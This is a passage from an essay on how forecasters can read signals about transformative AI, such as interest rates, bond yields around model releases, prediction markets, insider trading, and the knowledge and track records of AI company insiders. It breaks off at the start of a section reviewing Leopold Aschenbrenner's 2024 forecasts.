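The shares may have risen for other reasons, though. On 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb, so some buyers may have been acting on that report, although the shares had already gained 34 percent the previous November. Lithium was also selling well for grease and ceramics, and the company's profits nearly doubled in the first half of 1954. Alchian remembered a price of about $13 in December 1953, but the listed price was $5.125 at the end of that month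 and reached $13 only in late March. If he wrote the memo in January, as he recalled, he had little more than a few weeks of steep gains to go on. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) finds that stricter statistical tests support Alchian's conclusion, though the results depend somewhat on which months serve as the normal period.

Alchian's question was also unusually easy because he had only a handful of candidates, and one of them, lithium, was the main business of a small company. Newhard left out Westinghouse and DuPont because a change in one metal's prospects would barely affect such large firms. Forecasters have the same difficulty with Alphabet, whose share price depends on advertising as well as AI.

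### What interest rates should do before an AI boom

Some economists therefore look at government bonds, which have no direct connection with any AI company. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a textbook formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Impatience is ρ, the return people demand for waiting a year even if they expect to be no richer. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g. The last term, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ = 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from it. (Chow and colleagues write 1/σ where this formula has γ.)

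If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. The paper counts AI as transformative if world growth exceeds 30 percent a year.

To see where the 31 comes from, suppose a woman expects to be 30 percent richer next year. An extra dollar will then be worth only 1/1.3 as much to her as a dollar today, so she will lend a dollar only if she gets back $1.30 plus 1 percent for her impatience, or about $1.31. If borrowers offer less, she would rather spend the money now. When everyone reasons this way, borrowers have to offer more.

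Expected catastrophe also raises interest rates. If a lender sees a 2 percent chance each year that AI will kill everyone, she wants about 2 percentage points more interest, because she may not be alive to use the repayment. In the formula this counts as a higher ρ, and with growth of 2 percent the interest rate rises from 3 to about 5 percent. Investors who expect either abundance or extinction therefore push rates up, so a forecaster can look for signs of either belief without knowing which one people hold.

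The size of the rise depends heavily on γ. Economists usually set it somewhere between 0.5 and 5.

| γ | Rate at 2% growth | Rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 5 | 11% | 151% |

Even the lowest of these would be an extraordinary increase. Chow and colleagues also checked the relationship against data. They compared real rates on inflation-protected bonds with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and used professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real rates. Expected growth was nowhere near 30 percent in any of these countries, so the argument extends the relationship far beyond the data.

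In an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the same economists pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. The question was still open in March 2026, when Halperin explained in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had yet to show up in real rates.

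### Why low rates are weak evidence of disbelief

Rates would be very high if nearly everyone were sure of an AI boom, but a less confident belief would raise them surprisingly little. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that money will be worthless in 30 years, because everyone is either dead or has all they want. A bond that pays out in 30 years should then cost about 10 percent less, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield (the return from holding it until it pays out). A 50 percent chance would add 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore much stronger evidence against a confident consensus than against a belief that there is a 10 percent chance of either outcome, which most governments would want to know about.

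The same arithmetic applies if a few investors are certain and the rest have never thought about it. A market price roughly averages investors' beliefs, weighted by the money behind them. If believers hold 2 percent of the money, their certainty adds less than 0.1 percentage points to a 30-year yield, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

In theory, investors who expect AI to raise interest rates should bet on it until prices adjust. They could borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply once rates have risen. But if rates fall first, they could lose their money before they are proved right. If the yield on a 20-year bond falls from 3 to 2 percent, its price rises by about 22 percent, and an investor who put up $20 for every $100 of bonds sold would lose all of it. Ordinary people who share this view can't do much either, since few banks will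 lend against wealth that a theory about AI predicts over the next thirty years. Those who expect extinction can gain only by spending more before it comes.

Interest rates also move for other reasons. Investors want a higher yield if they fear default or inflation, or if they have to tie up their money for decades. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push rates up whether or not the data centres ever lead to transformative AI, so even a rise in rates would not necessarily mean that investors expect transformative AI.

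The formula leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more in case things go badly. Chow and colleagues give a version that subtracts ½γ² times the variance of growth. Suppose investors expect growth of 10 percent but are very unsure, with a standard deviation of 30 points. With γ = 1, the interest rate is 6.5 percent, compared with 11 percent if they were certain. With γ = 3, it is minus 9.5 percent. These numbers are extreme, but so are expectations about AI, and nobody has a good estimate of how uncertain bond investors are.

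Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related exception. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, an extra dollar may be worth as much to someone in 2050, when she is richer, as it is to her today. She then has good reason to save, and rates need not rise.

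AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who gets rich. Caleb Maresca of New York University modelled an economy in which AI does most human work and its profits go mainly to people who own risky assets. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. People who own few shares and fear for their wages want more safe savings, so they bid up the price of government bonds, which lowers the interest rate. Because the model's parameters were chosen, it shows only that fast growth and low rates can occur together, but the original argument depends on that being nearly impossible.

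### Bond yields around new AI models

Looking at *changes* in rates avoids some of these problems. If investors care about transformative AI, yields should move when they get news about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this idea. The July 2026 version covers the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. It measures how American government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and also from 15 before to 15 after.

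Yields *fell*, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some long-term bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 days before the release. Outside testers often see a model early, which makes the early start less surprising.

Many other things affected bond markets in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often chance alone would produce such a large change. They picked 30 random dates, with the same number in each calendar year, and repeated this 5,000 times. For the shorter window, a change that large appeared about one time in 25, after a correction for having tested many bonds at once. For the longer window it appeared about one time in eight, which is not strong evidence.

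The result became clearer when they separated the releases by whether the median forecast date for "general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier, as it did around 17 of them, or later, as it did around 13. Yields fell around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, and chance would produce such a fall less than one time in 100 in the shorter window and one in 25 in the longer one. They found no clear change around the other 13. Because one release in March 2023 came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, they needed to check that no single release explained the fall, and the result held when they removed any one of them. Removing two or three left its direction similar, but some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

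Good news about AI coincided with lower interest rates, which is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if good news means more growth. If the rule is correct, investors must have lowered their expectations of growth or come to think an extreme outcome, good or bad, was less likely. With γ = 2, the first explanation requires the average release to have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, or most of the growth in a normal year. The second requires each release to have cut the perceived yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. It is hard to see why each new chatbot would have changed investors' expectations so much in either of these ways. Changed odds of an extreme outcome also can't be the whole explanation, because the price of long-term ordinary bonds changed relative to that of inflation-protected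 ones. Those odds should not affect the relative price, since both kinds of bond are equally worthless where money is useless.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations for the fall in yields that don't require pessimism. In Maresca's, the gains go to shareholders and everyone else wants safety. In another, the wealthy save much of what they gain from AI and put some of it into bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether lower yields are bad news for growth, arguing that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi doubt that this explains the fall, because the cost of insurance against an American default did not change to match.

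MIT Sloan reported that the 2025 version of the study covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024. The fall in yields has persisted in a sample twice as large. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the method and found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The paper is a useful extension but not an independent replication, because it studies the same bond market over much the same period.

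Bond investors seem to respond to AI news, which counts against the idea that they have ignored it. But if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields don't show that investors expect little from AI. Nobody can work out a date for transformative AI from a fall in yields either, because the fall is consistent with investors expecting more growth or less.

### Share prices

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that if investors expected AGI, shares in whatever it needs would be expensive and shares in the companies it could replace would be cheap. But share prices are hard to interpret because an AI boom should raise both future profits, which push prices up, and interest rates, which push them down.

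If a company's dividends grow forever at the same rate as the economy, its shares are worth one year's dividend divided by r − g. With ρ = 1 percent and γ = 1, r − g is 1 percent at any rate of growth, so the shares cost 100 times the dividend whether the economy grows by 2 percent or 30. With γ = 2, raising growth from 2 percent to 30 lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to about 3. A real company's dividends can grow much faster than the economy if the company takes a larger share of it, so a high price for an AI company may only mean that investors expect it to beat its rivals. Fear of extinction also lowers share prices, and could offset some of the effect of optimism.

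Andrews and Farboodi ran their test on the S&P 500 index of large American companies and on Nvidia, whose chips several of the AI developers use. Neither moved much around model releases, whichever way the Metaculus forecast had moved. Nvidia's daily share price swings are so wide that 30 dates may be too few to detect a modest effect. The result for corporate bonds was stronger. Around the disappointing releases, investors demanded a larger premium for lending to companies instead of the government.

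### Betting on AI events

In prediction markets, people bet directly on whether an event will happen. On Kalshi or Polymarket, the two best-known platforms, a trader can buy a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 30 cents, traders are treating the event as roughly 30 percent likely. People have traded on when OpenAI would launch its products and, in November 2023, on whether Sam Altman would return as chief executive after the board removed him.

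A prediction market's price is a less reliable forecast when there is little trading. If the last contract sold for 30 cents, and sellers are offering 200 more at 32 cents, 300 at 40 and 500 at 50, one enthusiast with $434 can buy them all and move the apparent probability from 30 to 50 percent. In a busy market, other traders would quickly sell to her and push the price back down, but in a thin one the price may stay at 50 cents for days, and a journalist may report her opinion as the market's forecast.

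Long-range questions have a further problem, because a bet ties up money. If a contract on AGI by 2030 costs 5 cents, a trader who is certain it won't happen can put up 95 cents to bet against it and collect $1 in four years, a return of 1.3 percent a year. Unless the platform pays interest on her stake, she would do better with a savings account. So she doesn't bet, and the price continues to imply a 5 percent chance of an event she considers impossible. This problem hardly affects contracts that pay out within weeks, so their prices are more reliable.

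The outcome of a prediction-market contract also depends on its wording, so a trader who reads the rules carefully can beat one who knows more about AI. A contract on whether a company will "release" a model by 30 June needs a rule on whether a preview for 50 selected customers on 29 June counts. A contract on the "best" model has to name a ranking. If it names Arena, a leaderboard based on which of two answers people prefer, traders are betting on which model users prefer, and a model that is better at scientific research may lose.

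Wording can even change the direction of a forecast. Metaculus uses no money, but its questions need the same care. The question Andrews and Farboodi used requires a single system to pass a tough conversation test, control a robot and do well on several benchmarks. Another is whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Around the 13 model releases that pushed the forecast date on the first question later, the probability on the second rose three times and fell once. By autumn 2023 that probability was above 95 percent, which left it little room to rise in response to later models.

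### When insiders bet

Somebody already knows the answers to many of these questions. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026) quotes CNN on bets about what a politician will say in a speech, when the speechwriter knows the text. Similarly, hundreds of employees may know an AI company's launch date before it is announced.

In February 2026 OpenAI fired an employee after investigating the use of confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which cites WIRED's reporting. OpenAI has not named the person or described the trades. The analytics firm Unusual Whales also flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that bet on OpenAI events. In one cluster, 13 new accounts staked more than $309,000 in the hours before the company unveiled its web browser.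 The firm could see these bets because Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, though under pseudonyms. Such flags don't prove insider trading. For example, the owner of a new account that made more than $16,000 from Altman's return in 2023 may have had inside information or just a strong hunch.

Suppose a launch contract costs 30 cents and an employee knows that the launch is tomorrow. She buys 1,000 contracts at an average of 55 cents, raising the price to 80 cents. Anyone who checks the market that evening gets a much better forecast than they would have that morning. But she has paid $550 for contracts that will pay $1,000, and her $450 profit comes from the people who sold to her. They lost because they couldn't see the company's calendar, however well they had reasoned from public information.

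Alchian's method relied on trades like hers, or at least benefited from them, since insider trading was legal in 1954. The use of prediction markets to infer secrets worries the military as well. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders' bets are revealing plans to anyone who watches the prices.

The gain in accuracy may not last if other traders suspect that they are betting against OpenAI's staff, because they will demand a better price or stop trading, which makes the market thinner. An employee who can delay a launch also has a reason to bet against it and then cause the delay. The price would then be accurate only because she changed the launch date.

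The platforms have an interest in keeping ordinary customers, and regulators are watching them. Kalshi has reported suspicious trades to the American regulator, and ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes the industry's race to curb insider trading. *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports the argument of Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, that open trading records help to expose insiders. He has a stake in people believing this, although public records did let Unusual Whales find the suspicious accounts.

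A sudden jump in the price of a launch contract is a reason to expect a launch, whoever caused it. The same jump in a contract on AGI by 2035 deserves much less attention, because no employee knows when AGI will arrive.

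## What people close to AI developers can tell a forecaster

An employee who knows about tomorrow's launch could tell a forecaster instead of betting on it. People in her position can pass on private facts about the present (for example, that an unreleased model already does a week's programming without help), plans (that the company will release it in the spring) and predictions (that software firms will then halve their hiring).

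An employee of an AI developer might predict that its new model can do a programmer's work, that the company will release it in spring, and that hiring will then fall. She is most reliable about the programming, because she may have watched the model do it. The release also depends on safety tests, on rivals and on whether her managers change their minds. The fall in hiring depends on thousands of firms that she knows no better than anyone else. A forecaster might be 95 percent sure that the model can do the work, think a spring release 70 percent likely if it can, and think the fall in hiring 20 percent likely if the release happens. The chance that all three predictions are right is then about 13 percent.

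Even an accurate account of a company's plans can mislead if the research changes direction, as OpenAI's did before GPT-5.

### How far ahead private models are

Private facts are most useful when a capability exists inside a company long before outsiders can see it. These cases all come from OpenAI. The second column gives a date by which the company must have had the capability, so the real gaps may be longer.

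| Capability | Existed by | Announced | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (o1) | November 2023 | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| Gold-medal score on olympiad problems | July 2025 | July 2025 | Not planned for the following months |
| Ten results on open mathematical problems (GPT-6 Astra) | August 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
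| Hundreds more mathematical results | September 2026 | September 2026 | No date as of early October 2026 |

The gaps of seven months for GPT-4 and ten months for o1 come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites OpenAI's documentation for six months of internal access to GPT-4. Anthropic and OpenAI apparently also used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them.

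The olympiad result shows how much private knowledge can improve a forecast. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at under 20 percent, though on slightly stricter criteria. In June the mathematician Terence Tao had called such problems too difficult for AI to solve in real time. If the result had met the markets' criteria, a forecast of 20 percent would have received a Brier penalty of 0.64, while an OpenAI researcher who forecast 90 percent after watching the model write practice proofs would have received 0.01.

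OpenAI announced that result while the model was still private. Cumhuriyet's *Deneysel bir OpenAI modeli matematik olimpiyatlarında altın madalya kazandı* reports that the company did not plan to release it in the following months. Outsiders therefore learned of the capability early but could not test it. The same thing happened repeatedly in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a geometry conjecture that grew out of a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later described that model as unreleased at the time. Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that the ten advances came from an internal version of Astra, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported Astra's release in early September.

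In August, outsiders still didn't know how often Astra failed, though insiders did. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but Willison pointed out that it had not said how many others it had spent $2,000 on without success. The failure rate matters because a model that solves ten problems out of twelve is very different from one that solves ten out of a thousand.

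OpenAI was more forthcoming in October, when it published 722 manuscripts by a newer model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about one problem in eleven. The claims still need independent checking.

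Insiders can be wrong about private facts too. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts that in October 2025 OpenAI claimed its model had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős, when the model had only found published solutions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in February 2026 that an internal model had probably solved six of ten unpublished research problems, then withdrew the claim for one. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These mistakes came to light quickly because other people can check a proof.

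### What inside access is worth

Buck and Anders estimate insiders' usual advantage. Buck imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with all its private information, and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know a certain number of months from now. He would be indifferent between them if the crystal ball looked about two and a half months ahead. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar.

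This is one person's guess, and it concerns information that helps make AI safe rather than forecasts in general. Buck also talks to company researchers all the time, so a forecaster without such contacts would gain more than he would from a job at an AI company. As a rough scale, two and a half months is most of the wait for an answer to a question about next quarter's models, but only about 2 percent of the wait for an event ten years away.

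Some of the private facts Buck and Anders mention would have helped a forecaster. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. OpenAI's staff also seem to have learned early that more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on long tasks would not by itself bring enormous gains. Companies have little reason to announce such disappointments, so forecasters rarely hear about them.

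But an employee knows little about rival companies beyond gossip, and her own company keeps some projects from her. Buck thinks a technical employee is somewhat more than halfway between an outsider like him and the chief executive in how much she knows. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was better than most American developers had expected.

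Another way to measure the gap is to compare a private model's test results with those of public models. Anthropic made this possible in spring 2026 by publishing results for Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* found it a month or two ahead of public models on many benchmarks, about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, and roughly level with GPT-5.5 on computer security. Epoch AI combined the security tests differently and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview would then lead GPT-5.5 by four or five months of normal progress.

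Epoch attributes part of the confusion to there being two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April. An insider's account of a private model may therefore be out of date within a few weeks.

The gap between the models companies have and those they release may widen. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training them, but Buck and Anders expect a company with a secure lead to feel less of that pressure. It could keep its best model to speed up its own research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view on the question in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20 percent expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a powerful model, use it to teach cheaper ones, and sell only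 those.

If that happens, a trend based on public releases will underestimate what AI can already do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the pace of public progress would then depend on internal choices that outsiders can't examine. Inside information would be more useful and also harder to verify.

### The argument from proximity

In March 2025 two New York Times columnists used inside contacts to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, said that "person after person" from AI companies and government had independently come to him to warn that they now expected AGI in two or three years, rather than the five to fifteen they had once expected. Klein said they had changed their minds because of the products they were releasing and what they saw at work, and he thought they were right.

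His colleague Kevin Roose wrote soon afterwards that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand" (quoted in *Q&A*, a 2025 Columbia Journalism Review interview with the technology critic Max Read).

The argument has some force, because people who use next year's models today have evidence that nobody else has, and a change of mind is harder to dismiss than a long-held belief. Klein also anticipated the objection that his sources had a commercial interest in promoting AI. He interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI and did not work for an AI company.

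Buchanan's forecast was weaker than Klein's introduction to it. He doubted that a system able to do almost any cognitive task would quite arrive within about four years, though he expected "something like that". To explain his confidence, he mentioned clear trend lines he had seen in the White House. If those were mostly trends in public data, anyone could have extended them, and his job there added less evidence than it seemed to.

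In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus objected that Klein was too certain. Read complained in his newsletter that insiders had "been whispering stuff like this for years" and had little credibility about dates. He also quoted Roose, who said people at parties had asked him twice in one month whether he was "feeling the AGI". Such questions are evidence of what people at those parties believe, but a forecaster still has to find out why they believe it.

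It is too early to score the two- to three-year forecast that Klein reported, which runs out between March 2027 and March 2028. Scoring it then will still depend on what counts as AGI, a term Buchanan said he disliked.

### How company leaders' predictions turned out

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had resolved five predictions by prominent figures as of September 2026 and graded four as misses. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies. The table also includes the target that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025.

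| Forecaster | Prediction or target | Due | Verdict | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Missed | Performance or jobs |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed | What "smarter" means |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Missed | How much change counts |
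| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed | Whose code |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI will have an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | How much human help is allowed |

Amodei's prediction covered more than Anthropic, the company he runs, but Anthropic is among the places where it was most likely to come true. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. By that measure Amodei was close to right about one company, eight months late. The measure is generous because it leaves out work other than writing code. An engineer who spends a day deciding what to build and then has Claude write all the code has still done a good part of the job.

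The AI agents Altman predicted did reach some workplaces in 2025, so his prediction was correct if any paid use counts. He also wrote that they may materially change companies' output, which is a much stronger claim. The word "may" makes the forecast nearly impossible to score, because someone who gives an event a 30 percent chance can also use it.

Musk did not say how to test whether an AI is smarter than any human. The olympiad offers one narrow comparison. Cumhuriyet reports that 67 students won gold in 2025, so all of them did at least as well as OpenAI's model.

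Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would "do better" within five years. He is usually remembered as predicting that radiologists would lose their jobs. The Ledger graded him on employment, and found that the number of American radiologists had risen from 30,723 to 36,024. That increase is enough to judge his advice, but not to judge whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which was the part of the question he had expertise in.

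OpenAI's target was a plan, so the company could assign people and computing power to it. In the post that Pistillo quotes, Altman described an internal goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026", followed by a true automated researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

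The company thus chose the target, the definition and the measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The claim may be fair, since human interns need help too, but a stricter judge could have required a system that works alone and rejected the claim on the same data.

The Ledger picks what it calls the loudest predictions, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often such forecasts come true. The success was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher outside the companies, that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Company leaders have also admitted errors. In July 2026 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected.

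### Why insiders can mislead

AI companies raise money based on what they might build, and Read argues that a journalist who reports that AGI is near helps them do it. He cites OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which OpenAI's board could at the time end by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. The two companies had reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, adds that talk of AGI lends the technology "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to leave the companies alone.

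Commercial interest need not make anyone lie. A company can simply announce the ten problems its model solved and keep quiet about the rest.

Companies also choose whom to talk to. In August 2025 Altman told a group of reporters over dinner that investors were probably "overexcited", as SFist (2025) reports. That was useful to know, but only people OpenAI had let in heard it first-hand. A writer who expects to lose such invitations after a harsh article has a reason to be gentle. Even an independent writer will hear more from companies that think she will listen sympathetically.

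People who work on AI also talk to each other a lot. Buchanan told Klein that researchers discuss their techniques at San Francisco house parties. A forecaster could pick up private facts at these parties but is unlikely to find independent predictions. If five guests all expect AGI by 2028, they may have reached that date separately, or four of them may have heard it from the fifth.

Who chooses to work at these companies matters at least as much. If one qualified engineer in ten expects AGI within five years, and those engineers are nine times as likely as the rest to join an AI company, then the ten in every hundred who expect it would supply as many recruits as the other ninety. Half the new staff would expect AGI soon before they had learned anything at the company. A forecaster who polled them could easily mistake the belief that led them to take the job for something they had learned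 there.

It therefore helps to ask an insider what she believed before she joined and which observation changed her mind. If she names a particular experiment, the forecaster has private evidence to weigh. Klein's sources said their forecast dates had moved earlier, and who chooses to join can't alone explain that change. But outsiders also shortened their forecasts in those years, after using the same public products.

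Secrecy makes developers' claims harder to check. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, but did not say which ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians complained they could not check the claim. OpenAI released the manuscripts within weeks, but not the prompts. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted wants companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers cannot use.

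Most inside information gets no such check. A forecaster who hears in confidence from an employee that a model is "amazing" can't publish the remark, compare it with other people's, or prove a year later that anyone made it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the public learns what released systems can do at about the time of release, but that it is unclear whether companies assess their internal systems as carefully. If they don't, the employee may not know how good the model is either.

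### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that people who rely on a technology are more confident in it than the people who make it. The idea grew out of his work on the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers had doubts because they knew which assumptions lay behind the accuracy figures. The officials and managers who relied on the missiles had fewer doubts, and people who opposed the programme or favoured a rival weapon had the most. Plotted against distance from the technology, uncertainty starts fairly high, dips in the middle to form the trough, and then climbs.

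On this account, executives, investors, officials and well-connected journalists would make the most confident forecasts about AI, because they hear about the successes but usually haven't had to find out why a training run failed. Klein and Buchanan would both be in the trough. A chief executive might be too, despite working in the same building as the engineers, because much of what he knows comes from people who want to give him good news.

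The evidence for AI is thin and mixed. ChatGPT surprised its own makers, which fits MacKenzie's account. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that most people find AI modestly useful, while many of those who build it or use it obsessively fear that it could destroy humanity. In that report, the people closest to the technology seem the most convinced of its power.

The two accounts may be compatible, because an engineer can be sure that a system will be powerful and very unsure whether anyone can control it. Also, MacKenzie studied confidence in an existing machine, whereas a forecaster wants to know about machines nobody has built. A better test would ask people at different distances from AI development for probabilities on the same questions and score their answers. Until someone runs one, the trough is mainly a reason to talk to engineers as well as their bosses, and to ask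 them what isn't working.

### When insiders pay for what they say

Defenders of inside sources reply that insiders have reputations to lose. After the mistaken Erdős claim of October 2025, the executive who made it deleted his post, and the head of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. The embarrassment seems to have improved OpenAI's behaviour. According to Mentat's account, when OpenAI announced its geometry result the following May, those who verified the proof included Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who had exposed the earlier mistake.

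People close to AI developers are a good source for facts that others can check within days, but they are much less useful for long-range predictions. Musk, Altman and Amodei all missed dates in 2025, yet they still run their companies and investors kept funding them.

Insiders also say things that hurt their own interests, and such remarks deserve extra weight. Altman's comment about overexcited investors is a mild case, since he also said that bubbles form around something real. Pachocki went further in September 2026. Although his own company was in the race, he called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A cynic could answer that such warnings advertise the product by implying that it is powerful.

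It is harder to doubt the sincerity of people who resign, because giving up money is good evidence that they mean what they say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had left the largest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported more departures in February 2026. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested.

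A resignation is weaker evidence that the person leaving is right. The companies employ thousands of people, and those who stay have seen many of the same models. Some of them are worried too. Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun describes researchers who build their technology even though they think it might kill everyone. A resignation is also better evidence of how dangerous someone thinks AI is than of when they expect it to arrive.

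People who have left can speak more freely, and some, like the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have published detailed forecasts. But they no longer see unreleased models. If Buck's estimate is about right, most of what they knew about those models when they left will be public within a few months, and their longer-range predictions will rest on the same evidence as everyone else's.

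## Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, checked two years on

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argued that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner published the 165-page essay in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. It combines insider talk, companies' spending plans and trend lines. Many of its claims have dates attached, and enough time has passed to check many of its forecasts.

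Aschenbrenner had better access than most forecasters. He worked for the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then spent a year at OpenAI working on how to control AI systems smarter than people (Fortune, 2025). He says OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, The New Atlantis). In a note at the front of the essay, he attributes its contents to public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", so readers can't tell which claims he first heard at work.

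He also had something to gain, because he was starting an investment firm. In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel named its anchor investors as Patrick and John Collison, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. At the end of the essay's chapter on spending, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner hints about shares in Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, writing that the coming boom was "still not even close to fully priced in". Anyone who believed the essay had a reason to buy those shares or to invest with him.

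### Counting orders of magnitude

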